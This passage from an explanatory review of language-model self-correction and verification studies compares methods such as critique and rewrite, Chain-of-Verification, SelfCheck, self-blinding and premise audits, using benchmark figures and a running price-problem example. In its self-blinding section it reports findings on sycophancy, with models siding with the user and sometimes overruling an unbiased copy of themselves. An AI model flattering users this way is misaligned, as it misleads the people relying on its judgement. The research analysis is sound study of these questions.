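| Model | SAT | BBEH, open answers | Humanity's Last Exam | Codenames score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6 → 65.0† | 17.0 → 25.7† | 9.5 → 12.5 | 1.18 → 1.22 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6 → 93.6† | 28.8 → 31.9† | 11.0 → 13.5 | 0.99 → 0.89 |
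| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6 → 92.7† | 35.3 → 47.0† | 13.5 → 20.0† | 0.95 → 1.03 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7 → 82.9† | 38.2 → 43.4† | 16.5 → 23.5† | 1.20 → 1.29† |
| Gemini Pro | 97.0 → 100† | 80.9 → 82.3† | 34.2 → 35.4 | 1.89 → 2.07† |

"Gemini Pro" refers to Gemini 3 Pro Preview, except on Humanity's Last Exam, Wordle and Hangman, where Stav and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro because Google withdrew the preview during the study.

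The SAT results are the clearest. Stav and colleagues report that revision removed an average of about 66 per cent of the errors, although the accuracies they list give an average closer to 69 per cent. No model changed more than a few right answers to wrong ones. This is very different from the losses of 2023, and is what we would expect if models can correct themselves when checking is easy.

On the multiple-choice part of BBEH, Claude Haiku 4.5 started just above its break-even accuracy of 34.1 per cent, so the formula predicts a small loss. Revision repaired 12.75 per cent of all answers and damaged 13.25 per cent:

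35.00 + 12.75 − 13.25 = 34.50

Out of 400 questions, critique and rewrite corrected 51 wrong answers and made 53 right answers wrong. The number of correct answers fell by only two, but 104 answers changed between right and wrong.

Stav and colleagues then compared the 23 kinds of task in BBEH. They had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 score each one from 1 to 100 for how easy its answers are to verify and how much reasoning it needs. The average gain from revision had a rank correlation of 0.65 with ease of verification and 0.54 with the amount of reasoning needed, where 1 means identical rankings. The accuracy of the first answers was almost unrelated to the gain, so it is unlikely to explain these correlations.

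The scores are only a rough guide to any particular task or model. Zebra puzzles, in which the solver works out who lives where from a list of clues, gained the most, 16.2 points, despite a verifiability score of only 36. A bracket-matching task scored 83 but gained only 3.1 points. For Gemini 3 Pro, the correlation between verifiability and gain was just 0.13. The pattern is clearest at the bottom of the list, where film recommendation scored low on both measures and lost 4.3 points.

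The word games gave mixed results. In Codenames, the model gives a one-word clue that should lead a guesser to three target words and away from three decoys. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its clue in about 99 per cent of turns, and its score fell. Stav and colleagues suggest that a revision rate this high is a warning sign that the model is replacing its answers rather than assessing them. But Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite changed 85 per cent of its clues and improved, so frequent changes are not always harmful. In Wordle and Hangman, every average rose except Mistral's in Wordle, though only three of the ten changes were significant gains.

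The gains on BBEH are hard to interpret because the initial prompts ask for a short answer in a fixed format, while the rewrite prompt says that the model may think step by step. Some of the improvement could therefore come from extra reasoning steps, as it did for GPT-3.5 on CommonSenseQA. The Humanity's Last Exam test avoids this problem because both prompts ask for step-by-step reasoning, and only two of the five gains on it were significant.

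The study also doesn't compare revision with repeated sampling. Its results show that revision can improve on a single answer, especially when the answer is easy to check, but they don't show that revision is the best use of the extra generated text.

### Knowing what to fix

Medical questions are a harder case, since a model often can't verify a diagnosis by going through a list of conditions. *Can Large Language Models Self-Correct in Medical Question Answering?* (Zhan, Cui and Zhang, 2026) tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, both old models by then, on three sets of multiple-choice questions. The model reasoned step by step and answered. A second prompt had it act as a critical medical reviewer and look for factual errors or logical flaws. It could then keep its answer or write new reasoning and a new answer, up to ten times.

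| Question set | Questions | GPT-4o, before → after | GPT-4o-mini, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (US licensing exams) | 1,273 | 87.8 → 88.8 | 74.8 → 76.0 |
| HeadQA (Spanish specialist exams) | 244 | 91.4 → 90.6 | 79.1 → 79.1 |
| PubMedQA (research abstracts) | 500 | 70.8 → 69.0 | 71.6 → 69.6 |

The changes are small in both directions. GPT-4o approved more than 85 per cent of its first answers on every set. On PubMedQA, where 29 per cent of those answers were wrong, it must have approved nearly half of its errors, if not more. The format may have contributed, because the model had to state whether it was satisfied before writing any new reasoning. Liu and colleagues got worse results with this verdict-first order.

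*RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested more directly whether the difficulty lies in finding faults or in fixing them. Thirty-four models answered 1,000 problems in 11 fields, including law, mathematics and the humanities. Each problem has a checklist of about ten requirements, and GPT-4.1 judges whether the answer meets each one. An answer passes only if it meets them all. The models had five turns, including the first answer, but could stop earlier.

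In the self-refinement condition, the models received no feedback and hardly improved. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of them, went from 29.5 to 31.3 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 fell from 8.1 to 7.9. In the guided condition, Lee and colleagues told the model after each turn which requirements it had failed to meet. Claude Opus 4.1 rose from 18.7 to 98.4 per cent with this feedback, but only to 20.8 without it. Small models benefited less, and Llama 3.1 8B reached only 30.1 per cent.

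In a further test, Gemini 2.5 Pro received the whole checklist but no feedback on which requirements it had missed. It reached 75.8 per cent by the fifth turn. When models received feedback on only half of their checklists, they fixed most of what it covered and struggled with the rest. This fits the view of Kamoi and colleagues that feedback is the bottleneck.

More turns didn't solve the problem. Most models stopped at around the third or fourth turn with most of their answers still failing, and those that continued longer tended to score lower. DeepSeek-R1 wrote about 70 per cent less reasoning after its first turn. In one example, it mostly confirmed in its later text that the existing solution was consistent and didn't look for another approach.

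Some models did improve their answers without feedback. Claude Opus 4.1 gained 7.8 points on law problems, and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 5. Claude Sonnet 4 improved on the AIME, a mathematics competition, though it gained only 0.8 points on RefineBench as a whole.

The guided results overstate how well models can correct themselves with only a hint, because Lee and colleagues wrote most of the checklists from reference answers. For the price problem, such a checklist might include an item on whether the response applies the cut to 100. A model given that item doesn't have to find its own mistake, and the item already contains most of the solution. A customer who doesn't know the answer couldn't write it, but could still ask the model to state the price after each change.

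## Checks made without sight of the first answer or the biasing detail

In critique and rewrite, the model reads its first answer before judging it. A language model generates each token based on all the text before it, so if the first answer was 80, seeing it makes the model more likely to answer 80 again, and so does seeing the sentence "the changes cancel". Blind checks hide the first answer or the biasing detail to prevent this.

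Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, measured how seeing its first answer affects whether a model changes it. They asked Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, which of two latitudes was right for each of 2,000 cities, then let it answer again. The second prompt either showed the first answer or replaced it with "xx", and sometimes added advice from a fictitious second model. Gemma changed its answer in 32.5 per cent of cases when the first answer was hidden and 13.1 per cent when it was visible. When the first answer was visible and the advice was blank, Gemma never changed its answer.

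These figures count every changed answer, whether or not the change was an improvement. A model that can't see its first answer will sometimes give a different one by chance, and the new one may be worse. But a checker that sees the first answer and always keeps it can't correct any mistakes.

### Chain-of-Verification

*Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues, 2023) describes a procedure in which the model writes a draft, writes questions that would test the draft's claims, answers them without seeing the draft, and then revises the draft to fit the answers. In one example, ChatGPT lists Hillary Clinton among politicians born in New York. When asked separately where she was born, it answers Chicago, so the final list omits her.

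The variants differ in what the prompt contains when the model answers the checking questions. In the joint version, the model writes and answers the questions in a single prompt that also contains the draft. The two-step version puts all the questions in a new prompt without the draft, and the factored version gives each question its own prompt. Dhuliawala and colleagues tested the three versions on Llama 65B, a model from early 2023. The scores below are on a scale of 0 to 100.

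| Task | Draft only | Joint | Two-step | Factored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lists from Wikidata (share of names that are right) | 17 | 29 | 36 | 32 |
| Lists from Wikipedia categories (same measure) | 12 | 15 | 21 | 22 |
| Factual questions with several answers (F1) | 39 | 46 | not tested | 48 |
| Biographies (share of facts with support) | 55.9 | 60.8 | not tested | 63.7 |

F1 combines the share of the model's answers that are right with the share of all the right answers that the model gives. Hiding the draft improved every score, but the joint version had already produced more than half of the gain on three of the four tasks. For biographies, a further variant used separate prompts to compare each checking answer with the draft before revising. This variant scored 71.4, so the comparison added more than hiding the draft did.

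Over the 56 Wikidata questions, the two-step version cut wrong names from about 165 to 38, but it also cut correct ones from about 33 to 21. That may be a good trade for a list of facts, where a wrong entry can be worse than a missing one, but it would be a poor one for a problem with a single answer.

The method relies on models correctly answering separate questions about facts they get wrong in a long answer. Only about 17 per cent of the names in Llama's Wikidata lists were right, but it answered about 70 per cent of the individual questions about those names correctly. In the factored version, open questions worked better than yes-or-no questions on the Wikipedia lists, with 22 per cent of names right compared with 19 per cent. ChatGPT tended to agree with whatever fact a yes-or-no question contained.

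For the price problem, useful checking questions would be "What is 80 plus 25 per cent?" and "What is 100 minus 25 per cent?" The model answers 100 and 75. The second answer conflicts with the 80 in its draft, so it changes the 80 to 75. But the model writes the questions with the draft in its context, so they can repeat the draft's mistake. It might write "What is 25 per cent of 80?" and correctly answer 20, which seems to confirm that the rise and the cut are equal.

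### SelfCheck

*SelfCheck* (Miao, Teh and Rainforth, 2023) applies the same idea to each step of a reasoning trace. The model first states the step's goal, then identifies the earlier steps and parts of the question that the step depends on. It then redoes the step from a new prompt that contains only that goal and those inputs, so it doesn't see the original step. Finally, it compares the two versions and decides whether the new one supports the original, contradicts it, or isn't directly related to it.

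The results give a confidence score for the whole solution. If c steps are contradicted and u comparisons are unrelated, the score is

w = 2 / (1 + e^(c + 0.3u))

SelfCheck gives a solution with no failed checks a score of 1, and one contradiction lowers the score to 0.54. Steps that pass don't raise the score, because a longer solution isn't more likely to be right. SelfCheck then uses the scores as weights in a vote among several solutions, without rewriting any of them.

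Miao and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 two attempts at each of 500 questions per test. They compared weighting the answers with an unweighted vote, which can only choose at random when the two attempts disagree. On MathQA, a set of multiple-choice maths problems, weighting raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 59.2 to 64.6 per cent and GPT-4's from 78.3 to 80.9. On the easier GSM8K, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 87.1 to 86.9 per cent.

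Part of SelfCheck's benefit came from splitting up the task. In a smaller test on 100 MathQA questions, it told right solutions from wrong ones with 66.7 per cent accuracy, where guessing would give 50. Asking GPT-3.5 to check the whole solution gave 55 per cent. Asking it to check each step directly, with the same selected inputs, gave 63.1 per cent, or 64.2 with a worked example. Regenerating each step instead of checking it directly added only about 3 points, which is weak evidence of a benefit with 100 questions.

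In the price problem, the only step is "the changes cancel". A good description of its goal would be "find the price after both changes", with the starting price and the two percentages as inputs. The model then calculates 100 and 75, which contradicts the original step, and the solution scores 0.54. If the model instead describes the goal as "cancel the two changes", the new step starts from the old mistake. The model might also select the customer's note as an input, since the note is part of the question.

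### Backward verification

Another method shows the model the answer but hides part of the question. In *Large Language Models are Better Reasoners with Self-Verification* (Weng, Zhu and colleagues, 2022), the model treats a candidate answer as a fact, replaces one number in the problem with X, and solves for X. If the result matches the original number, the candidate gains a point. The model repeats this ten times for each of five candidates, and the candidate with the most points becomes the final answer.

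Suppose the final price is 80 and the starting price is X:

X × 1.25 × 0.75 = 80, so X ≈ 85.33

The starting price in the question is 80, so the candidate fails. A final price of 75 gives X = 80 and passes. However, a model that still cancels equal percentages will get X = 80 for the wrong candidate and approve it. Hiding the size of the cut may work better, because the model then has no equal percentages to cancel. It has to calculate what percentage cut takes 100 down to 80, and it gets 20% instead of the 25% in the question.

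On GSM8K, the method raised the score of an early version of GPT-3.5 from 60.8 to 65.1 per cent. Adding it to self-consistency raised the same model's score only from 78.0 to 78.3, and by no more than 0.4 points on any of the six arithmetic tests. Weng and colleagues also note that some numbers can't be recovered from the answer. If someone works nine hours on Friday and the question asks about weekend earnings, the answer doesn't depend on the nine. For questions without suitable numbers, they ask the model whether all the statements are true together, which is closer to an ordinary check. *Forward-Backward Reasoning in Large Language Models for Mathematical Verification* (2023) uses a simpler template for the backward questions and combines their results with votes from ordinary solutions.

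### What hiding the answer leaves in place

These three methods were designed for models that are now obsolete. More recent studies test the methods' assumption that a model makes different mistakes on a second look than on the first. Hiding the answer changes the context, but the model still has the same weights (the numbers, learned in training, that determine its output) and the same gaps in its knowledge.

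Suppose a model gets 20 per cent of one kind of question wrong. If its errors are independent, a blind second attempt will be right on 80 per cent of the questions it missed, and the disagreement will expose the error. But if the errors come from missing knowledge, the second attempt will miss the same questions, and the check will find nothing when the wrong answers match. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) raises this objection to Chain-of-Verification in fields such as engineering, where a model without outside data may confirm its own errors.

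Different models often make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined multiple-choice questions that two models both got wrong. On one leaderboard, the two models chose the same wrong option about 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. Agreement was higher between models from the same company and between more accurate models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent.

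A model also seems to be a particularly poor judge of its own errors. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) studied 37 models on nine benchmarks. They gave a checking model a problem and a proposed answer, then compared the accuracy of the answers it accepted with the accuracy of all the solver's answers. Accuracy improved least when models checked their own answers and most when the checker came from an unrelated model family. Better solvers were also more likely to accept their own wrong answers. Lu and colleagues suggest that reasoning models may already check their work while solving, which leaves fewer errors for a second check to find.

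*PROVE* (2026) reports a similar pattern for newer models on questions about medical images. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini and Qwen each did worst when checking their own answers. The measure was the chance that a checker rates a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5. Self-checks scored 0.726 overall, and checks by another model scored 0.821. The higher figure appears to come from GPT-5.4, the strongest checker, so some of the gap may reflect its ability rather than its independence.

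The same model can still catch errors if the second check brings something new. *VeriHarness* (2026) lists several ways this can happen. Disagreement between several attempts can show the model what to investigate, a narrow task lets it concentrate on one claim, and a targeted search or recalculation can turn up evidence the first attempt missed.

A reviewer has to read the work but need not see the conversation that produced it. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, planted 150 errors in 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts by Claude Opus 4.6, and had the same model review them. Reviewing in a fresh session gave an F1 of 28.6 per cent, compared with 27.1 for a single review in the original session and 21.7 for a second review there. The fresh review scored significantly higher than the second review, but not significantly higher than the single review, and it still missed nearly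 three quarters of the errors. The records are also weak. Song excluded one run because most of its findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the results file, and the other runs have no raw output to check.

A follow-up, *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), compared two fresh reviews by Claude with one by Claude and one by a different model. The mixed pair found 56.7 per cent of the planted errors, and the two Claude reviews found 42.7 per cent. But the mixed pair wasn't significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so its advantage may come from using a better reviewer.

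### Self-blinding

An obvious solution to a biasing detail is to tell the model to ignore it. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, tested this instruction on GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, neither of which is a leading model any more.

The first task had 65 decisions about a person, such as whether to approve a loan. The researchers wrote each decision in eight versions, one for each combination of two genders and four racial groups, and in a blinded version that mentioned neither gender nor race. They then compared the model's preference for "yes" over "no" in each of the eight versions with its preference in the blinded version. They measured the preference in logits, the natural logarithm of the odds, so a difference of 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

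| What the model was told | Qwen: average distance from blinded answer | GPT-4.1: average distance |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about bias | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Do not discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Decide as if you didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Consider only a redacted copy, with the original still visible | 3.81 | 7.25 |

Every instruction moved the answers further from what the model would have said without the information. The first three reduced some of the differences between groups, but both models still favoured Black people, and Qwen's preference for women grew slightly under two of them. With the redacted copy, the group differences were no longer significant, but individual answers were still far from the blinded ones. In a scholarship case, GPT-4.1 originally favoured men by 0.67 logits, but it favoured women by 1.95 when asked to decide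 as if it didn't know. A large shift in logits doesn't always change the decision, since it can make an almost certain answer more certain.

The second task tested sycophancy, the tendency to side with the user. Each of 60 disputes included both people's accounts, and the test changed only the labels identifying which account was the user's. Labelling an account as the user's moved Qwen towards it by 16.1 logits and GPT-4.1 by 9.3. Qwen's bias stayed above 11 logits under every instruction. GPT-4.1's fell to between 2.5 and 6.6 under most instructions, but telling it not to be sycophantic produced a bias of 5.9 logits against the user.

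As a remedy, Christian and Mazor let the model send a prompt to a fresh copy of itself. In the decisions about people, the models used this tool in only 8 to 35 per cent of cases when told to ignore race and gender or to answer as if they didn't know them. Their redactions were often incomplete. Qwen left gendered pronouns in most of its prompts, and both models sometimes omitted the question.

Christian and Mazor tested what a model would do with a properly blinded answer. They wrote the redacted prompts themselves and showed the model the reply a copy of it gave to them. In the decisions about people, both models usually accepted the copy's reply. Their answers were closer to the blinded ones than when they had no instruction, and no significant bias for or against any group remained.

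In the disputes, Qwen accepted the copy's verdict in 89 per cent of cases when it went against the user and 94 per cent when it favoured the user. For GPT-4.1, the figures were 76 and 83 per cent. Both models therefore still showed some sycophancy, though much less than with instructions alone.

Christian and Mazor conclude that the models were sometimes knowingly sycophantic, because they had the copy's unbiased answer and rejected it. That seems too strong. GPT-4.1 also overruled 17 per cent of the copy's verdicts that favoured the user, so siding with the user can't explain all of its disagreement. Whatever biased a model's original answer could also bias its decision to overrule the copy, without the model recognising it.

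For the price problem, the model would send a copy of itself the question without the customer's note. If the copy answers 75, the model can correct its own answer of 80, or overrule the copy and leave a record of doing so. If the copy also answers 80, the model can make this mistake even without the note, so removing the note won't fix it.

### When blinding is impossible

Blinding does harm when the hidden detail is relevant. Suppose the customer's note had said that the shop calculates both percentages from the original price. The answer would then be 80, and a copy that hadn't seen the note would wrongly change it to 75. Similarly, a patient's sex can bias a diagnosis but can also be necessary for making one. Christian and Mazor left age out of their experiment partly because one of the original scenarios was about joining the army, where the law sets age limits. They also acknowledge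 that a fair decision sometimes requires knowing about a characteristic.

Other details are irrelevant but hard to remove. Deleting the word "woman" from an application does little if "she" appears in the next sentence, and a first name or the name of a school can reveal the same information. Removing every clue may also remove the experience that the decision should depend on. Someone also has to suspect a detail before they can hide it, which is easy with the customer's note but might not be with a misleading phrase in the question itself.

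## Audits against a fixed list of premises, steps and faults

A fixed list defines in advance what counts as a problem, while a prompt that only says to find problems leaves that to the model. The list can have the auditor check whether the question supports each premise, whether each step follows from the ones before it, or whether the draft meets each requirement. In the price problem, the list should lead the auditor to the false premise that both percentages apply to the same amount.

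Four recent designs ask the auditor to fill in different things:

| Design | What the auditor fills in | A good entry for the price problem |
|---|---|---|
| Audit-of-Understanding, by Abdaljalil and colleagues | "Supported" or "missing" for each premise, with a reason | "Both percentages apply to the same amount": missing |
| ContextGuard, by Jin and colleagues | Confirmed reasoning, grounded evidence, possible omissions, possible errors | "The changes cancel": possible error |
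| SAVER, by Yuan and colleagues | The type of fault, the step it occurs in, and a test for the repair | Step 1: unjustified inference |
| RAudit, by Chang and Geng | Four scores from 0 to 1 | A low score for evidential support |

### Premises checked before the answer

Audit-of-Understanding uses three prompts. The first asks the model to list the smallest set of assumptions, facts and subgoals that a solution needs, without solving the problem yet. The second asks it to label each item "supported" or "missing", using only what the question states or clearly implies. The third asks it to answer using only the supported items, cited by number. If an essential item is missing, the model should give a conditional answer or explain why it can't give an exact one.

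For the price problem, the model might list these premises:

- G1: The starting price is 80.
- G2: The price rises by 25 per cent, and then the new price falls by 25 per cent.
- G3: Both percentages apply to the same amount.

The auditor should mark G3 as missing, because in the question the shop cuts the new price. The model then calculates 100 and 75 using only G1 and G2.

This works only if the model lists the false premise. A model that treats equal percentage changes as cancelling out might list only that the two percentages are equal. The question supports that premise, so it passes, and the model makes the same mistake when it solves the problem. The model might also list "the answer is 80" as a premise, which would pass because the customer's note says so.

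In the formal version, Q is the question and G⁺ is the set of premises that pass. If an answer is simply right or wrong, the method chooses the answer y with the highest probability given both:

answer = the y that maximises P(y | Q, G⁺)

Abdaljalil and colleagues prove that if the auditor never makes a mistake, the answer can't depend on an unsupported premise. This follows almost directly from the definition, because the formula uses only the premises that passed. But the third prompt still shows the model the rejected premises and tells it not to use them. In Christian and Mazor's experiments, models could not reliably ignore details that remained visible.

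A second result covers auditors that make mistakes. For premise i, let αᵢ be the chance that the auditor rejects it when it is supported, and βᵢ the chance that the auditor accepts it when it is not. Compared with a perfect auditor, the added expected error is at most

Σ βᵢuᵢqᵢ + Σ αᵢpᵢΔᵢ

Here uᵢ is the chance that the premise is unsupported, and qᵢ is the chance that the answer uses it if the auditor wrongly accepts it. In the second sum, pᵢ is the chance that the ideal answer would use the premise, and Δᵢ is the most that losing it can add to the error. If the auditor wrongly accepts G3 in 10 per cent of runs and the model uses it every time, this adds at most 10 percentage points to the error rate on the price problem. The bound doesn't cover premises that the model never lists, and it assumes that the model reasons perfectly from those it has.

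The experiments used three small models on school maths problems. Mistral 7B scored 48 per cent on GSM8K, 64 on MultiArith and 74 on SVAMP, 4 to 8 points higher than with an ordinary chain of thought. Phi-3.5, the most capable of the three, improved only marginally.

Abdaljalil and colleagues also claim gains of up to 45 points, but these are over weaker baselines. The 45-point gain is over self-consistency, a vote among 20 attempts, which must have scored only about 19 per cent on MultiArith. A single chain of thought scored at least 56 per cent there. A vote should not normally do so much worse than a single attempt, so there may have been a mistake in running or marking the baseline. The smaller gains are more believable, but they have no confidence intervals, and the method uses three prompts while the baseline uses one.

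### Protecting what is already right

ContextGuard is for tasks with many requirements, where a rewrite can easily break something. Jin and colleagues tested it on CL-Bench, a set of 1,899 tasks that require a model to apply information from long documents. Each task has 16.6 requirements on average, and a judge model decides whether the answer meets each one. If zⱼ is 1 when the answer meets requirement j and 0 when it doesn't, the score for a task with m requirements is

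s = z₁ × z₂ × … × zₘ

One failure therefore makes the whole score zero. If a draft already meets 16 requirements and a rewrite has an independent 1 per cent chance of breaking each of them, the chance that it breaks at least one is about 15 per cent. Yet many drafts need only a small repair. In 48.3 per cent of the tasks Qwen3.5-4B failed, it had missed no more than three requirements.

The model puts confirmed reasoning and grounded evidence on a protected list and may revise only the possible omissions and errors. It also checks for faults typical of the kind of task, such as steps in the wrong order or missed exceptions to a rule. It then revises the draft once.

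These are the results for Qwen3.5-4B, including versions of ContextGuard with one part removed:

| Method | Tasks solved (per cent) |
|---|---|
| First answer only | 9.64 |
| Self-Refine, one round | 10.48 |
| ContextGuard | 13.85 |
| Without the task-specific checks | 12.84 |
| Without the reminder | 12.22 |
| Without the protected list | 11.06 |
| Without the four-category audit | 10.53 |

ContextGuard solved about 80 more tasks than the first answers did, while Self-Refine solved about 16 more. Most of the difference came from the protected list. Without it, the model still had a list of things to fix but did only slightly better than Self-Refine.

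Part of the gain comes from the "reminder", which repeats the instructions before the model writes its draft and isn't included in the baseline. Without the reminder, ContextGuard's gain falls from 4.2 to 2.6 points, which is a fairer estimate of what the audit and revision add. The larger Qwen3.5-9B improved from 10.43 to 15.80 per cent with the full method. Jin and colleagues tested only these two models, on one benchmark, and their main results don't include self-consistency.

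Protecting a list of confirmed reasoning from changes lowers the damage rate, but it can also lower the repair rate when the auditor confirms something false. For example, if the model wrongly confirms that "the changes cancel", its instructions forbid it to correct the mistake.

### Steps checked before an agent acts

An agent can store an unsupported conclusion in memory and reuse it later, so Yuan and colleagues want agents to check their reasoning before acting. Their system, SAVER, first writes four lines of reasoning under different instructions, such as stating assumptions first or looking for evidence first. It then selects two that differ in structure and audits both.

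The auditor judges how well the question, the earlier steps and the available evidence support each step, on a scale from 0 to 1. A step that scores below 0.5 counts as unsupported. For a trace of L steps, the rate of unsupported steps is

U = (steps with support below 0.5) / L

The trace in the price problem has only one step, so U is either 0 or 1. The auditor then names the type of fault and the step, and writes a test that the repair must pass. For "the changes cancel", the test might require the step to state which amount each percentage applies to. The repair aims to minimise

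(number of failed tests) + λ × (size of the change)

where a larger λ favours smaller edits. SAVER repeats the audit and repair for up to ten rounds.

One of the paper's examples is a question about how many people an arena seats. One line of reasoning gives 3,700, a guess from a range of 3,500 to 4,000, and another identifies the right arena but cites nothing about its capacity. The auditor flags both faults, and the repair replaces the guess with the exact number from a source.

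The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B on HotpotQA, in per cent:

| Method | Exactly right answers | Traces with no detected fault | Unsupported steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 38.3 | 24.9 | 27.4 |
| Debate among several agents | 43.1 | 36.7 | 23.9 |
| SAVER | 43.7 | 81.4 | 9.1 |
| SAVER without auditing | 43.8 | 42.7 | 26.7 |
| SAVER without repair | 44.0 | 33.7 | 37.6 |

SAVER gave more right answers than a single chain of thought, but removing the audit or the repair didn't lower its accuracy. The same was true on 2WikiMHQA, another set of questions that need several facts, where accuracy was 47.7 per cent with repair and 48.1 without. The improvement over a single chain probably comes from generating several lines of reasoning and choosing between them.

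The audit and repair greatly reduced the number of detected faults. But Yuan and colleagues scored every method with the same audit protocol that SAVER uses, so SAVER had already revised its reasoning to pass that audit. All six of their benchmarks test question answering or fact checking. They don't measure whether reasoning with fewer faults prevents later mistakes in an agent's memory or actions, and preventing those mistakes is the main reason for SAVER's design.

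### Legal, ethical and psychological lists

The faults listed in these designs mostly concern logic and evidence, but Li-Chen, Lobo-Santos and colleagues tried lists from other fields in *Trustworthy AI Through Dual-Role Reasoning*. In their method, a model first drafts an answer as a helpful assistant, then becomes a critical evaluator within the same response and writes the final answer.

The legal evaluator has seven tools, including precedent, legislative intent and standards of evidence. The ethical one has eight, including duties, consequences and care for others. The psychological one also has eight, including looking for cognitive biases and estimating uncertainty. For comparison, a fourth evaluator goes through the same stages but simply reflects on the draft. The researchers ran all four on six models, including two versions each of Llama 4 and Gemma 3.

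Critique based on these theories raised accuracy by 6.12 per cent on a test of truthfulness but lowered it by 6.10 per cent on a test of bias. In the bias test, models abandoned conclusions that the text supported and chose neutral answers instead. For example, if a text says that the older of two applicants missed an appointment, a model checking its answer for age bias might answer that it is impossible to tell which one did.

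The theories had a clearer advantage against adversarial attacks, which are prompts written to make a model misbehave. The attacks' success rate was 15 to 25 percentage points lower with the theories than with plain reflection. But Li-Chen and colleagues also gave each evaluator a different personality. The psychologist was sceptical, for example, while the plain evaluator was thoughtful. The effects could come from the attitude as well as the list.

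### RAudit's scores and loop

In RAudit, the auditor scores the reasoning instead of listing its faults. The scores cover logical validity, evidential support, consideration of alternatives, and causal alignment, which is whether the reasoning is the kind the question needs.

Causal alignment depends on distinguishing three kinds of question: what tends to occur together, what would happen if someone intervened, and what would have happened if the past had been different. Evidence that two things occur together can't by itself answer the last two. A model that uses only a correlation to argue that a policy will work should get a low score for causal alignment.

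The four scores combine into an overall score, ρ. If ρ reaches 0.8 and the auditor finds no specific fault, the system returns the answer. Otherwise the auditor, which never sees the correct answer, writes a critique and the model tries again, for up to five rounds. If the score is still too low, the system should decline to answer and say what evidence is missing.

The scorer is meant to come from a different model family than the model it scores, so this is not a pure self-audit. The default scorer, GPT-4o, meets this requirement for Llama, Gemini and Claude, but not for the GPT models.

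### Recovery from a misleading hint

Chang and Geng tested only old models, giving each one 500 GSM8K problems with a confident but wrong hint, much like the customer's note. The first three columns show accuracy in per cent, and the last shows the gain in percentage points with its 95 per cent interval.

| Model | No hint | With hint | After a stern audit | Gain from the audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
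| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 92.4 | 83.6 | 89.4 | 5.8 ± 4.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.2 | 90.2 | 96.6 | 6.4 ± 3.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.8 | 92.6 | 95.8 | 3.2 ± 2.9 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 95.8 | 91.6 | 95.2 | 3.6 ± 3.1 |
| GPT-4o | 97.2 | 91.6 | 94.8 | 3.2 ± 3.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.4 | 95.4 | 98.0 | 2.6 ± 2.2 |

In one case, Llama correctly added 20 and 25 in its trace but answered 50 to match the hint. When the auditor pointed out that this answer didn't match the 45 in the trace, Llama changed it to 45. An auditor can find this kind of error without knowing the right answer. RAudit should also catch a model that works out 75 for the price problem and then writes 80 to agree with the customer.

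Chang and Geng say that Llama exceeded its original ability, but 96.6 and 96.2 per cent are too close to distinguish. A larger problem is that the paper gives inconsistent figures for the stern audit's gains. Its count of changed answers shows 46 repaired and 32 damaged over about 3,000 audits, a net gain of 14, or about half a percentage point. The gains in the table add up to about 124 answers. The two sets of figures may use different first answers, since accuracy before the audit was 94.5 per cent in the count but averaged about 91 per cent in the table.

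The experiment also lacks a simple control, such as asking the model to try again without the hint. Some of the critiques revealed the answer. In one, the auditor stated the correct total of 3,140 and asked why the model had answered 3,771. The auditor had no answer key, but the total was already in the trace.

### Mixed results on causal questions

The causal questions describe a situation with a built-in trap, such as a third factor that affects both the supposed cause and the effect (a confounder). In the strongest version of the audit, the critique names the trap, and the model has to draw a diagram of the causes before it answers. These are the results in per cent, with gains in points:

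| Model | First accuracy | Gain | Right answers damaged | Detected errors left uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 46.9 | +0.9 | 32.4 | 51.1 |
| GPT-4o | 51.8 | −2.2 | 22.3 | 47.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 49.6 | +0.9 | 22.3 | 51.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 40.7 | +9.7 | 29.3 | 49.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 33.2 | +8.0 | 21.2 | 55.2 |

The paper gives each gain an interval of ±3.0 points, based on 1,000 questions per model. But the percentages match whole numbers of answers out of 226, the sample size given for a related test. If the sample was actually 226, the intervals should be at least twice as wide, though those for Llama and Claude would probably still exclude zero.

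Chang and Geng think the audit brought out causal knowledge that Llama and Claude already had. A simpler explanation is that these two models' first answers were the least accurate, so they had more wrong answers to fix and fewer right ones to spoil. The examples printed in the paper mostly have two possible answers. If that is typical, a model that is right a third of the time could improve just by changing answers at random.

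About half of the detected errors remained after the audit. One reason is that the auditor often named the wrong trap, and a model that tries to fix the wrong fault may leave the real one in place. When the auditor reported a confounder, it was right 86 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for selection bias and 15 per cent for feedback loops.

### Changing the tone or the judge

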